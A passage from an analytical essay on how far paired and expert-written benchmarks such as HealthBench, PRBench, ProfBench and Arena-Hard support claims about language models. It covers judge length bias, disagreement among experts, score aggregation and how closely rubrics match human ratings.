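*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. If a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it can plausibly solve textbook linear algebra questions, but the claim that it reasons like a human expert needs far more support. Likewise, the claim that a model scores 0.60 on HealthBench needs little evidence beyond the test itself. The claim that it gives good medical advice also needs evidence that the rubrics cover what matters to patients. The claim that it is robust needs evidence about fields, users and conditions that neither benchmark includes.

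Critics disagree about how much to conclude from missing evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues think a benchmark that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Their view seems more reasonable, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another.

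Passing tests in two fields is especially weak evidence that a model does well in all fields. If a model does well in a share *q* of all fields and researchers pick two fields at random, it passes both tests with probability $q^2$. A model that does well in only 70% of fields therefore passes both 49% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, two passes rule out only models that do well in fewer than 22% of fields. Ruling out every model that does well in fewer than 90% would take 29 passes in a row.

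That calculation is harsh on general benchmarks in one respect, because they cover many subjects. But they usually have too few prompts on each subject, as BiGGen Bench does, to establish that a model is good at any one of them.

The calculation is generous in another respect, because researchers don't pick fields at random. They probably choose medicine so often because HealthBench is public and ready to use. Bean and colleagues similarly found that 27% of benchmarks used at least some questions chosen because they were readily available, while 17% used any random sampling. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. HealthBench's many conversations make its estimate for medicine more precise, but they don't show how the model would handle a tenancy dispute.

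### Two tests with one judge

A second test also adds less if it tends to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that each of two tests measures a model's quality with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the two errors have correlation *r*. The error in their average then has variance $\sigma^2(1+r)/2$. The average of *n* unrelated tests would have error variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

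$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2}{1+r}$$

Two tests count as 2 independent tests if their errors are uncorrelated, as 1.3 if the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.5, and as 1.1 if *r* is 0.8. Shen and colleagues' bound for rubric criteria contains the same penalty for correlation.

Researchers cannot observe *r* directly. They can calculate how closely two benchmarks' scores agree across many models, but the scores may agree because strong models really are better at both medicine and everyday requests, or because both benchmarks reward the same irrelevant habit.

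In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating these sources by measuring several traits, each by several methods. Two methods of measuring one trait should agree closely, and measures of different traits should agree less, even if they use the same method. Bean and colleagues cite the 1959 paper for the ideas of convergent and discriminant validity.

If a group of models' medical scores from an LLM judge correlated at 0.8 with their general scores from the same judge, but at only 0.5 with doctors' grades of the same medical answers, the medical scores would reflect the judge more than the quality of the answers. A paired suite with a single judge can't detect this because it measures two traits with only one method. It also needs at least some answers that people grade, or tests that a program can check.

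The choice of method can have a large effect. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) kept the outputs of image-and-text models fixed and changed only the rule for scoring answers that the grading program couldn't read. Accuracy moved by up to 22 percentage points, though this is an extreme case from a different kind of test.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied LLM judges and found that the model under test accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Such a low share isn't alarming by itself, since averaging over many questions removes much of the variation between questions, but averaging doesn't remove a judge's own preferences. In the analysis with nine judges, on three benchmarks a single judge couldn't reach the conventional reliability level of 0.8 with any number of questions.

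The most obvious bias that two benchmarks could share is towards longer answers. Many of HealthBench's criteria test completeness, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. If the judge on the general benchmark also gives longer answers higher scores, a training method that only makes answers longer will raise both scores, and the two gains will look like independent evidence of improvement. To reduce this bias, LLMReference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists length-adjusted HealthBench scores where it can. Reporting answer length beside both scores would be a simple first check.

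### Average or minimum?

Papers often average their results across several benchmarks. Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARES*, which compared four training rewards. They used language models to turn documents into about 102,000 questions, each with a reference answer and its own rubric. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these questions with each reward. The first reward used the question-specific rubrics, the second applied the same generic criteria to every question, the third measured similarity to the reference answer, and the fourth was a judge's overall mark without a rubric.

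The table gives scores on HealthBench, WritingBench and the instruction-following test IFEval. The seven-test average also includes a knowledge exam, school mathematics and two programming tests.

| Training reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of HealthBench and WritingBench | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific rubrics | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
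| Generic rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 51.8 |
| Similarity to reference answer | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 43.6 | 46.3 |
| Judge without a rubric | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

HealthBench and WritingBench form a paired suite, but choosing a model by its average score on the two would have meant choosing the wrong one for most purposes. The model trained with the reference-answer reward has the highest average on the pair but scored only 10.5 on IFEval. The model trained with question-specific rubrics has the lowest average on the pair, although it ranks first on all seven tests combined.

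Li and colleagues interpret their results in terms of "cross-benchmark robustness" and point out that no reward scores highest on every benchmark. But the question-specific rubrics' lead depends on IFEval. On the other six tests, they average 52.3, compared with 52.8 for the generic rubric. The results give much stronger support to the narrower claim that question-specific rubrics protect instruction following better than these alternatives.

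The scores are weaker evidence for transfer and retention. About 14% of the training questions concern medicine and health, so HealthBench doesn't test this model in a new field. The main comparisons also have no row for the untrained model, so they can't show whether the model lost any abilities during training.

Taking the minimum instead of the average would expose the 10.5, but a low minimum can also reflect a hard test. The other three rewards all have their lowest score, 34 or 35, on one of the programming tests, apparently because that test is hard for such a small model. A fairer version measures how far each reward falls short of the best score on each test, then takes the largest shortfall. The question-specific rubrics still do best on this measure, but only narrowly, at 8.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the generic rubric, 20.7 for the judge without a rubric and 44.3 for the reference-answer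 reward.

*Position* (2026) treats the minimum as the cautious end of a family of averages that weight each score according to its rank. Equal weights produce the ordinary average, while putting all the weight on the lowest score produces the minimum. The minimum makes most sense when one quality is useless without another, as fluent advice is when the facts are wrong. It makes less sense when a user needs only some of the abilities tested.

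The same choice arises within a single benchmark. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, scored o3 at 0.96 for not discouraging essential vaccinations, but 0.48 for taking severe allergies into account. A good average does little to protect a patient with a severe allergy. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

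Adding more varied benchmarks would catch more weaknesses, but it makes a combined ranking less stable. Suppose model X scores 0.60 in medicine and 0.70 on general requests, while model Y scores 0.50 and 0.78. X has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.64. If a different scoring scale halved the gap in medicine, Y would have the higher average, even though the models' order on each test stayed the same. If one model scored higher on both tests, no such change of scale could alter which model came first.

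Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this effect in seven benchmark suites that average scores across tasks. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on that task. Such changes could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs on OpenLLM, whose tasks often rank models differently, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank them similarly. The correlation between disagreement in task rankings and this kind of instability was 0.96.

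Zhang and Hardt also applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to suites that combine rankings instead of scores. The theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't apply directly to most suites, because it assumes that every combination of rankings can occur. How unstable a suite is therefore depends on its tasks and models. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the scores separately and requiring a good result on each, if they accept that some models cannot be clearly ranked against each other.

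### Why a pair is still useful

The second benchmark is still useful because one bad score can refute a claim of robustness, even though two good scores can't establish it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, TICK looked like a success on the general scores alone, but its HealthBench Hard score refuted the claim that it was robust.

A good result on a second benchmark is stronger evidence of robustness if that benchmark detects damage reliably. Suppose that 30% of training methods damage a model's general abilities, and that a general benchmark detects 80% of those cases and wrongly indicates damage in 10% of the others. If the benchmark shows no damage, the chance of damage falls from 30% to about 9%. If both benchmarks use the same judge, and its bias toward long answers cuts the detection rate to 40%, the chance falls only to about 22%.

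Salaudeen and colleagues point out that when a training procedure improves results on multiple tasks, it tends to improve results on new ones too. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a gain on both benchmarks will bring some benefit elsewhere. The gain doesn't show how large that benefit will be in a particular field, or whether the model will answer the same question equally well when another person asks it.

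## What do expert-written rubrics add, and how far do experts agree?

A lawyer who writes a rubric can say which parts of the right advice matter most in a given case and which plausible additions would make it worse. That judgment is the main reason to include an expert benchmark in a paired suite. But lawyers disagree with one another, and so do doctors, which limits what we can conclude from a score.

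### What specialists put in a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) includes a task about a New Hampshire man who filmed a police officer during a warrantless search of his house. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best way to fight the charge before trial.

An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision on recording the police. It earns 8 for noting that the state's wiretapping law requires a knowing intent to break it, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss. It loses at least 8 points for raising stock pretrial defences, such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial. A generalist writing the rubric would probably have considered a long list of defences thorough.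 Another defence lawyer might also dispute the penalty, because suppressing evidence is a standard response to an illegal search.

Medical rubrics often require a response to refer the case to others. In HealthBench's haemophilia case, for example, telling the clinician to call for help at once is worth 10 points. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists appropriate escalation among the qualities that physicians' rubrics assess, along with accuracy, safety and awareness of context.

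Specialists also set thresholds. In one PRBench task, the user asks what early warning triggers a bank should set to keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. An answer gets 10 points only if it includes at least three triggers with numbers, such as a liquidity ratio within 10 percentage points of the legal minimum. A generalist writing the rubric might have accepted "watch for falling liquidity", which doesn't tell the bank when to act.

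Experts in a field can still write flawed rubrics. PRBench's rules forbid redundant criteria, but at least four criteria in the wiretapping rubric reward versions of the same point, that the officer couldn't expect privacy, and three of those are worth 8 points each. Making this one argument well is therefore enough to meet most of these criteria, and an answer that relies on a different argument meets none of them.

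### PRBench

PRBench comes from the data company Scale AI. Its 182 contributors wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, along with 19,356 criteria. They based the tasks on questions that they or their clients would ask. The lawyers all have a law degree, and the finance contributors have a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. The tasks span 114 countries and territories.

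Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, each weighted from −10 to +10. The writer first assigns each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", which limits its weight to a narrow range. A second expert then reviews and edits the task, and software checks the criteria against the writing rules.

Finally, experts who hadn't written the task marked each criterion as justified or not, and they accepted 93.9%. This is reassuring about errors, but the test is fairly easy to pass because reviewers will usually accept a reasonable criterion, even if they would never have thought of it or would have given it half the weight. The figure also doesn't measure what the rubric left out.

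Agreement was lower when experts used the rubrics to grade answers. On 101 tasks, two experts each decided which criteria the answers from two models met. Akyürek and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgments on which the two experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same number of passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The PRBench experts reached a kappa of 0.589, so experts can nearly all accept a criterion and still disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets it.

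PRBench uses the same scoring formula as HealthBench, but Akyürek and colleagues add a second version for comparing models on a single quality, such as legal accuracy. The usual formula breaks down if all of a task's criteria for that quality are penalties, because there are no positive points to divide by. The second version measures how far an answer lies between the worst possible total and the best:

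$$\tilde{s}=\frac{\text{points earned}-\text{lowest possible total}}{\text{highest possible total}-\text{lowest possible total}}$$

For the invented example of the man with the tight chest, the lowest possible total is −6 and the highest is 20. Answer A, with 17 points, scores 23 / 26, or 0.88, and Answer B, with −1, scores 5 / 26, or 0.19. Under the usual formula they scored 0.85 and −0.05. The second version has the advantage of giving the same score whether the doctor takes off 6 points for suggesting an antacid or awards 6 for not suggesting one. Under the usual formula, the score depends on that choice.

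Expert criteria also show where a model fails. GPT-5 met 64% of a group of criteria about international and corporate tax law, while Grok 4 met 16%. A tax lawyer choosing between them could not see this gap in an overall score.

### ProfBench and XpertBench

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, has fewer tasks, but more work went into each. Its 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, call for multi-page reports of the kind a professional might ask a junior colleague to write. Thirty-eight experts wrote the tasks and criteria, spending 10 to 20 hours on each task, and weren't allowed to use language models. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which suggests that even experts often write poor first drafts of criteria.

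Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did use language models to help write the rubrics for *Xpertbench*, a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 tasks in seven fields, including law, education and healthcare. An expert wrote each task with a reference answer, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubric, and an expert revised it. At least one more expert in the field then reviewed the result. This saves labour, but an expert who starts from a draft may be less likely to notice what is missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, with no obvious benefit to its own score, since it came last of the fourteen models.

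| Benchmark | Launch | Tasks | Highest overall score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | November 2025 | 1,100 | 0.51 in finance, 0.50 in law |
| ProfBench | October 2025 | 80 | 65.9% (GPT-5) |
| XpertBench | April 2026 | 1,346, of which 245 make up the graded subset | 66.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The table shows how hard the tests were when they appeared, but readers can infer little from it about current models. OpenAI, for example, has since moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The scores also aren't comparable across rows. PRBench subtracts points for bad content, whereas ProfBench and XpertBench use only positive weights, so harmful advice lowers a score on those two only if it causes the answer to fail some other criterion.

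XpertBench's differences between fields are more reliable than its overall ranking. The top three models' overall scores were within 1.7 points of one another on 245 tasks, too close to establish which was best. In finance, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.3%, but in engineering and applied science GPT-5.4 scored 42.8% and Claude 49.6%. Harder tasks could explain why both did worse in engineering, but not why their order reversed. In a paired suite, a good score in medicine therefore can't substitute for scores in finance or law.

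Experts agreed much more closely on ProfBench than on PRBench. When two more specialists regraded 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria from ProfBench, agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. The wording of the criteria is a likely reason. One ProfBench criterion is whether a report on a vaccine-funding body states that breaching its liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A grader only has to find that statement. Many of PRBench's legal criteria require graders to decide whether an answer "argues" or "recognizes" something, which is harder. But the two studies also used different fields and answers, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

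### HealthBench Professional and its length adjustment

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on requests from clinicians. According to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, physicians wrote the conversations, which cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. In about a third of them, the physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so a score doesn't estimate how well a model does on a typical day in a clinic.

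OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains the correction for the advantage that longer answers have. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how much the score rose with length, and now subtracts that amount. For an answer of *L* characters with a raw score of *S* out of 100, the adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}}=S-c\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

The constant *c* is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. An answer of 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them.

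The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September and corrected later that month. Lengths are mean characters per answer.

| Model | Professional: raw | Length | Adjusted | HealthBench: raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
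| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has the highest raw score of the three models, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted score. On HealthBench Professional, the three rank in the same order with or without the adjustment, so the evidence of progress there is much stronger.

The adjustment is an improvement, but a crude one. It subtracts the same amount for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters about a drug interaction. It also can't be valid for very short answers, since on HealthBench Hard it would add 15.7 points to a blank reply. OpenAI estimated the constants from its own models, so they may not suit models that make better or worse use of extra length.

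From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score rose by 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional but by only 1.8 on HealthBench. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. It believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, where mostly measurement noise keeps them from scoring higher. Disagreement among the doctors may be one source of this noise.

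### How often doctors disagree

The 22.5% disagreement rate on HealthBench's consensus criteria comes from 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. The judgments cover 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion, and exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of these pairs.

The doctors agreed about 77.5% of the time. About 77% of all the judgments were passes, so two doctors who passed answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the figures for PRBench and ProfBench. The consensus criteria are reused across thousands of conversations, so they can't specify the exact content of a good answer as ProfBench's criteria do.

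Doctors also disagree when diagnosing patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists diagnosed 75.3% of breast biopsies correctly, but only 48% of borderline cases with abnormal cells.

To find out where the variation comes from, they fitted a model in which each judgment, 1 for met and 0 for not met, is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the physician, an effect for the criterion, and whatever is left over:

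$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

| Source | Share of the variance in judgments |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few of them are consistently harsh or lenient graders. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more, because answers meet some criteria far more often than others. But the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree, so removing a few bad criteria wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

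Part of the 82% residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise in the doctors' judgments, must come from differences between the answers, because the model has no term for the answer. If one answer tells a patient to see a doctor and another doesn't, the two get different verdicts, and that difference goes into the residual even if every doctor agrees about both. A rough calculation from the 22.5% disagreement rate suggests that such differences account for about a quarter of the residual, and disagreement between doctors for the rest.

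Most attempts to predict the disagreements failed. The medical specialty of the question made little difference. Whether doctors were grading within their own specialty didn't seem to matter either, though this result relies on inferring each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A statistical model that used the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion did no better than chance.

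Missing information was one of the few factors linked to whether experts agreed. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

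Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement among doctors by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. A plausible explanation is that when the evidence on a treatment is mixed, doctors can agree that a good answer says so. But if a user doesn't mention their age or whether they are pregnant, each doctor may imagine a different patient and grade the answer for that one.

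The comparison is observational, though. Criteria about seeking more context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%, so the criteria attached to these conversations may account for some of the effect. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Adding the missing details should help, but most of the disagreement would probably remain. Some of it may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which the study couldn't measure because no physician graded the same case twice.

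Another approach lets the model ask for the information it needs. *TeleMedBench* (2026) tests systems that run a whole online consultation, from taking the history to writing the notes. It penalizes them for omitting necessary care and for errors in anything extra they recommend. Its private set has 417 real Chinese consultations. Letting the model ask removes one source of disagreement but may add another, because experts grade a different conversation for each model.

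### What disagreement means for small gaps

A model could score above 77.5% on HealthBench, because a judge that consistently applied one doctor's reading could still award full marks. Differences of a few points can also be meaningful, because random disagreements largely cancel out over a big benchmark. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation. If disagreements were independent and the weights equal, the standard error would be about 11 points for one conversation's score, about 1 point for the mean over 100 conversations, and only 0.15 points for the mean over 5,000.

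Consistent differences of opinion don't cancel out across conversations, and neither do an LLM judge's preferences. If the physicians who wrote the rubrics prefer more warnings than most of their colleagues do, every model that gives fewer warnings loses points repeatedly.

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3 points on HealthBench after the length adjustment. If 22.5% of the available points depended on judgments that two doctors would disagree on, and the models were equal on everything else, a 5.8-point difference on the disputed part would produce the whole lead, and a different panel might reverse it. If doctors disagree at the same rate on HealthBench Professional, the 4.2-point gap there between the same two models would require a difference of nearly 19 points on the disputed part, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of panel.

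Researchers could check this directly by reporting two scores, one for the criteria doctors agree on and one for the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend something similar. A model that leads only on the disputed criteria has matched the preferences of one group of doctors, which is a much weaker achievement than giving better medical advice. Most cases have only two graders, however, so current data can show that a judgment is disputed but not which side most doctors would take.

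### Expert opinion or clinical guidelines?

Some critics think expert opinion is the wrong standard. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2025 critique of HealthBench by Mutisya and colleagues, who suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of version-controlled clinical guidelines may increase disagreement. Guideline authors review the evidence systematically and publish dated revisions, so anyone can check whether a recommendation is current. A rubric from 2025 has no such record, and its author may have relied on what they learned in medical school.

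The disagreement data only partly support the idea that guidelines would make graders agree. Three language models classified about 70% of the content of the consensus criteria as value judgments, although they agreed with one another only moderately. A guideline can settle the dose of insulin, but it can't settle how much of a short reply should address a patient's fear of needles, or supply the patient's missing age. Doctors also didn't disagree more where the medicine itself was uncertain, which is where one might expect an official recommendation to help most.

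The objection is stronger when applied to correctness. Two doctors who share an outdated habit will agree with each other, and a model graded on a rubric that encodes the habit will lose points for following newer evidence. High agreement among experts, such as ProfBench's 0.912, does not prevent this.

But guidelines can't replace experts either. They differ between countries, many of their recommendations rest partly on expert consensus, and someone still has to decide which ones apply to a 45-year-old with diabetes and a fear of needles. It makes sense to tie factual criteria to a dated guideline wherever one exists, and to leave priorities and communication to practitioners. PRBench's wiretapping rubric does something similar by naming the court decisions an answer should rely on, so anyone can see which criterion needs to change if a court overturns one.

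## What do broad open-ended benchmarks add?

A general benchmark can show that a model has become worse at tasks a medical rubric doesn't cover, such as debugging code or planning a holiday, if it includes prompts that need the damaged ability. It also gives a rough estimate of how well a model handles the whole mix of requests people make, though this too depends on which prompts it contains.

### Whose requests?

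The early general benchmarks had few prompts or easy ones. MT-Bench has 80, all handwritten, and AlpacaEval's 805 include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 recipe tasks. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from WildChat, a collection of a million real user conversations. They kept English conversations of at most five exchanges and removed toxic ones and near-duplicates. They then had three language models rate the difficulty of each task and dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest, they sampled 1,500 tasks in roughly WildChat's proportions of coding, writing, planning and so on, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

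Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, instead designed Arena-Hard mainly to tell models apart. They grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts by topic, and a language model counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for expert knowledge. Only prompts with at least six qualified, and the benchmark uses two from each of 250 topics. This selection helps separate models. When Li and colleagues applied it to WildChat, the confidence intervals of 86.7% of model pairs didn't overlap, compared with 75.6% for 250 random prompts. But selecting for difficulty also changes the mix of tasks. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard.

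A benchmark's mix of tasks can determine whether a model seems to have improved. Suppose training raises a model's coding score by 5 points and lowers its score on everything else by 5. The model gains 0.7 points on a benchmark with 57% coding tasks and loses 3 on one with 20%. The task mix may also have affected results on AlpacaEval, where a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 3 70B by 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model led by 60.4 to 53.9. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge.

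For *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two language models invent writing tasks instead of collecting real requests. The tasks span 100 subject areas, from tender proposals to continuing a novel, and the models added requirements for style, format or length. Thirty annotators collected source material, such as financial statements, and five experts revised unrealistic tasks. The resulting 1,239 tasks cover many kinds of writing that a sample of chats might miss, but their proportions reflect the designers' choices rather than users' habits.

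### Checklists, win rates and marks

Each WildBench task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For an essay on the G20 summit, two of the questions are whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and whether it includes ancient Indian historical references, as the user requested. The judge uses the checklist to list the answer's strengths and weaknesses, then gives a single mark *S* from 1 to 10, whereas HealthBench adds up points. The final score averages 2(*S* − 5) over the tasks, so a barely acceptable answer counts as zero. Removing the checklists lowered the correlation with human ratings on Chatbot Arena only from 0.925 to 0.905, so the checklists may be more useful for explaining marks than for improving them.

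WildBench also has a pairwise score. A judge compares the model's answer with a baseline model's and gives 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse, and −1 if much worse. The score depends heavily on the baseline. On a scale from −100 to 100, Llama 3 70B scored 50.2 against Llama 2 70B but −19 against GPT-4-Turbo. Lin and colleagues therefore average over three baselines.

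Arena-Hard uses only pairwise comparison, with one baseline. According to the instructions in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge writes its own answer first, compares both models' answers with it, and considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. It chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the verdicts into a strength β for each model, such that

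$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

The reported score is the model's win rate against the baseline, so 50 means the two are equally good. Because the score is relative, if the model and the baseline both recommend the wrong drug, the model can still win by explaining its choice more clearly.

The 2024 version of Arena-Hard is now mostly of historical interest, and researchers in 2026 often use Arena-Hard v2. It has 500 hard prompts, many of them about software or mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Studies score it differently. *SPARD* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge, while other studies use the later GPT-4.1. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has the judge rate creativity, relevance and language from 1 to 10 instead of making pairwise comparisons.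 Arena-Hard v2 scores from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

On WritingBench, a language model writes five criteria for each task and describes what would earn high and low marks on each. A judge marks the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the score is the average. Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do the judging more cheaply.

### How specific should the criteria be?

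Zhan and colleagues measured how much closer judges come to human marks on BiGGen Bench when each prompt has its own criteria. They had four language models use different criteria to mark 2,780 answers that people had already marked, covering 695 prompts. They withheld the benchmark's reference answers because judges tended to rely on them and overlook the rubric. The table gives the correlation between each judge's marks and the human marks.

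| Criteria | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "how well does it address the instruction?" | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| Coarse, from MT-Bench | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| Domain-level | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Model-written for each prompt | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 |
| BiGGen Bench's own for each prompt | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

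With GPT-4o mini and Llama as judges, the model-written rubrics achieved a little over 40% of the gain that came from replacing coarse criteria with BiGGen Bench's own. The domain-level criteria, which cover areas such as logic and factual accuracy, did clearly worse than the coarse ones only with those two judges. The best correlation with human marks, 0.556, leaves about 70% of their variance unexplained, although averaging over many prompts removes some of that error.

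Wu and colleagues found the same order on WritingBench. Human annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 tasks, and the researchers measured how often two AI judges agreed with them. With criteria written for each task, ChatGPT-4o agreed 79% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87%. Agreement was 69% and 65% with one fixed list for all tasks, and 40% and 59% with a separate list for each domain, even though domain experts had designed the lists. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the tasks. A criterion that suits most legal documents could mislead a judge about an unusual one.

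### One average, several abilities

A general benchmark can also miss losses outside medicine. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one they had trained with their own method and one, Rubicon-Preview, that other researchers had trained with rubrics as the reward. IFBench, like IFEval, uses programs to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs of each test.

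| Benchmark | Starting model | Rubicon-Preview | Weng and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 | 30.6 ± 0.9 | 39.2 ± 1.8 | 38.5 ± 1.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.3 ± 1.3 | 82.1 ± 1.6 | 82.6 ± 1.4 |
| WritingBench | 74.4 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 79.2 ± 0.4 |
| IFEval | 85.4 ± 0.1 | 82.7 ± 0.8 | 87.5 ± 0.4 |
| IFBench | 35.9 ± 1.0 | 33.7 ± 0.4 | 39.3 ± 0.7 |
| Average | 60.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 |

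Rubicon-Preview gained 8.6 points on Arena-Hard v2 but lost 2.7 on IFEval and 2.2 on IFBench. A reader who saw only its Arena-Hard score or its five-test average would miss these losses. They are larger than the spread between runs, but all three runs used the same prompts, so they don't measure how much the losses would vary with new prompts.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with a rival's model isn't controlled, because the training data and settings differ. Their own model improved on all five tests, but its training included about 5,000 instruction-following prompts and programs that checked explicit constraints, so it was trained on the skill IFEval measures. In a controlled experiment on a smaller model, adding those programs to the reward raised the IFEval score from 65.7 to 69.2. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that their method is better than Rubicon's,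 but much better evidence that training can improve some general abilities while weakening others.

Even the two parts of Arena-Hard v2 can rank models differently. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 75.7 on creative writing, while OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 55.5. On the hard prompts, o3-mini led by 66.1 to 51.1. A single ranking of these two models on "general" requests would therefore mean little.

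### Length and formatting

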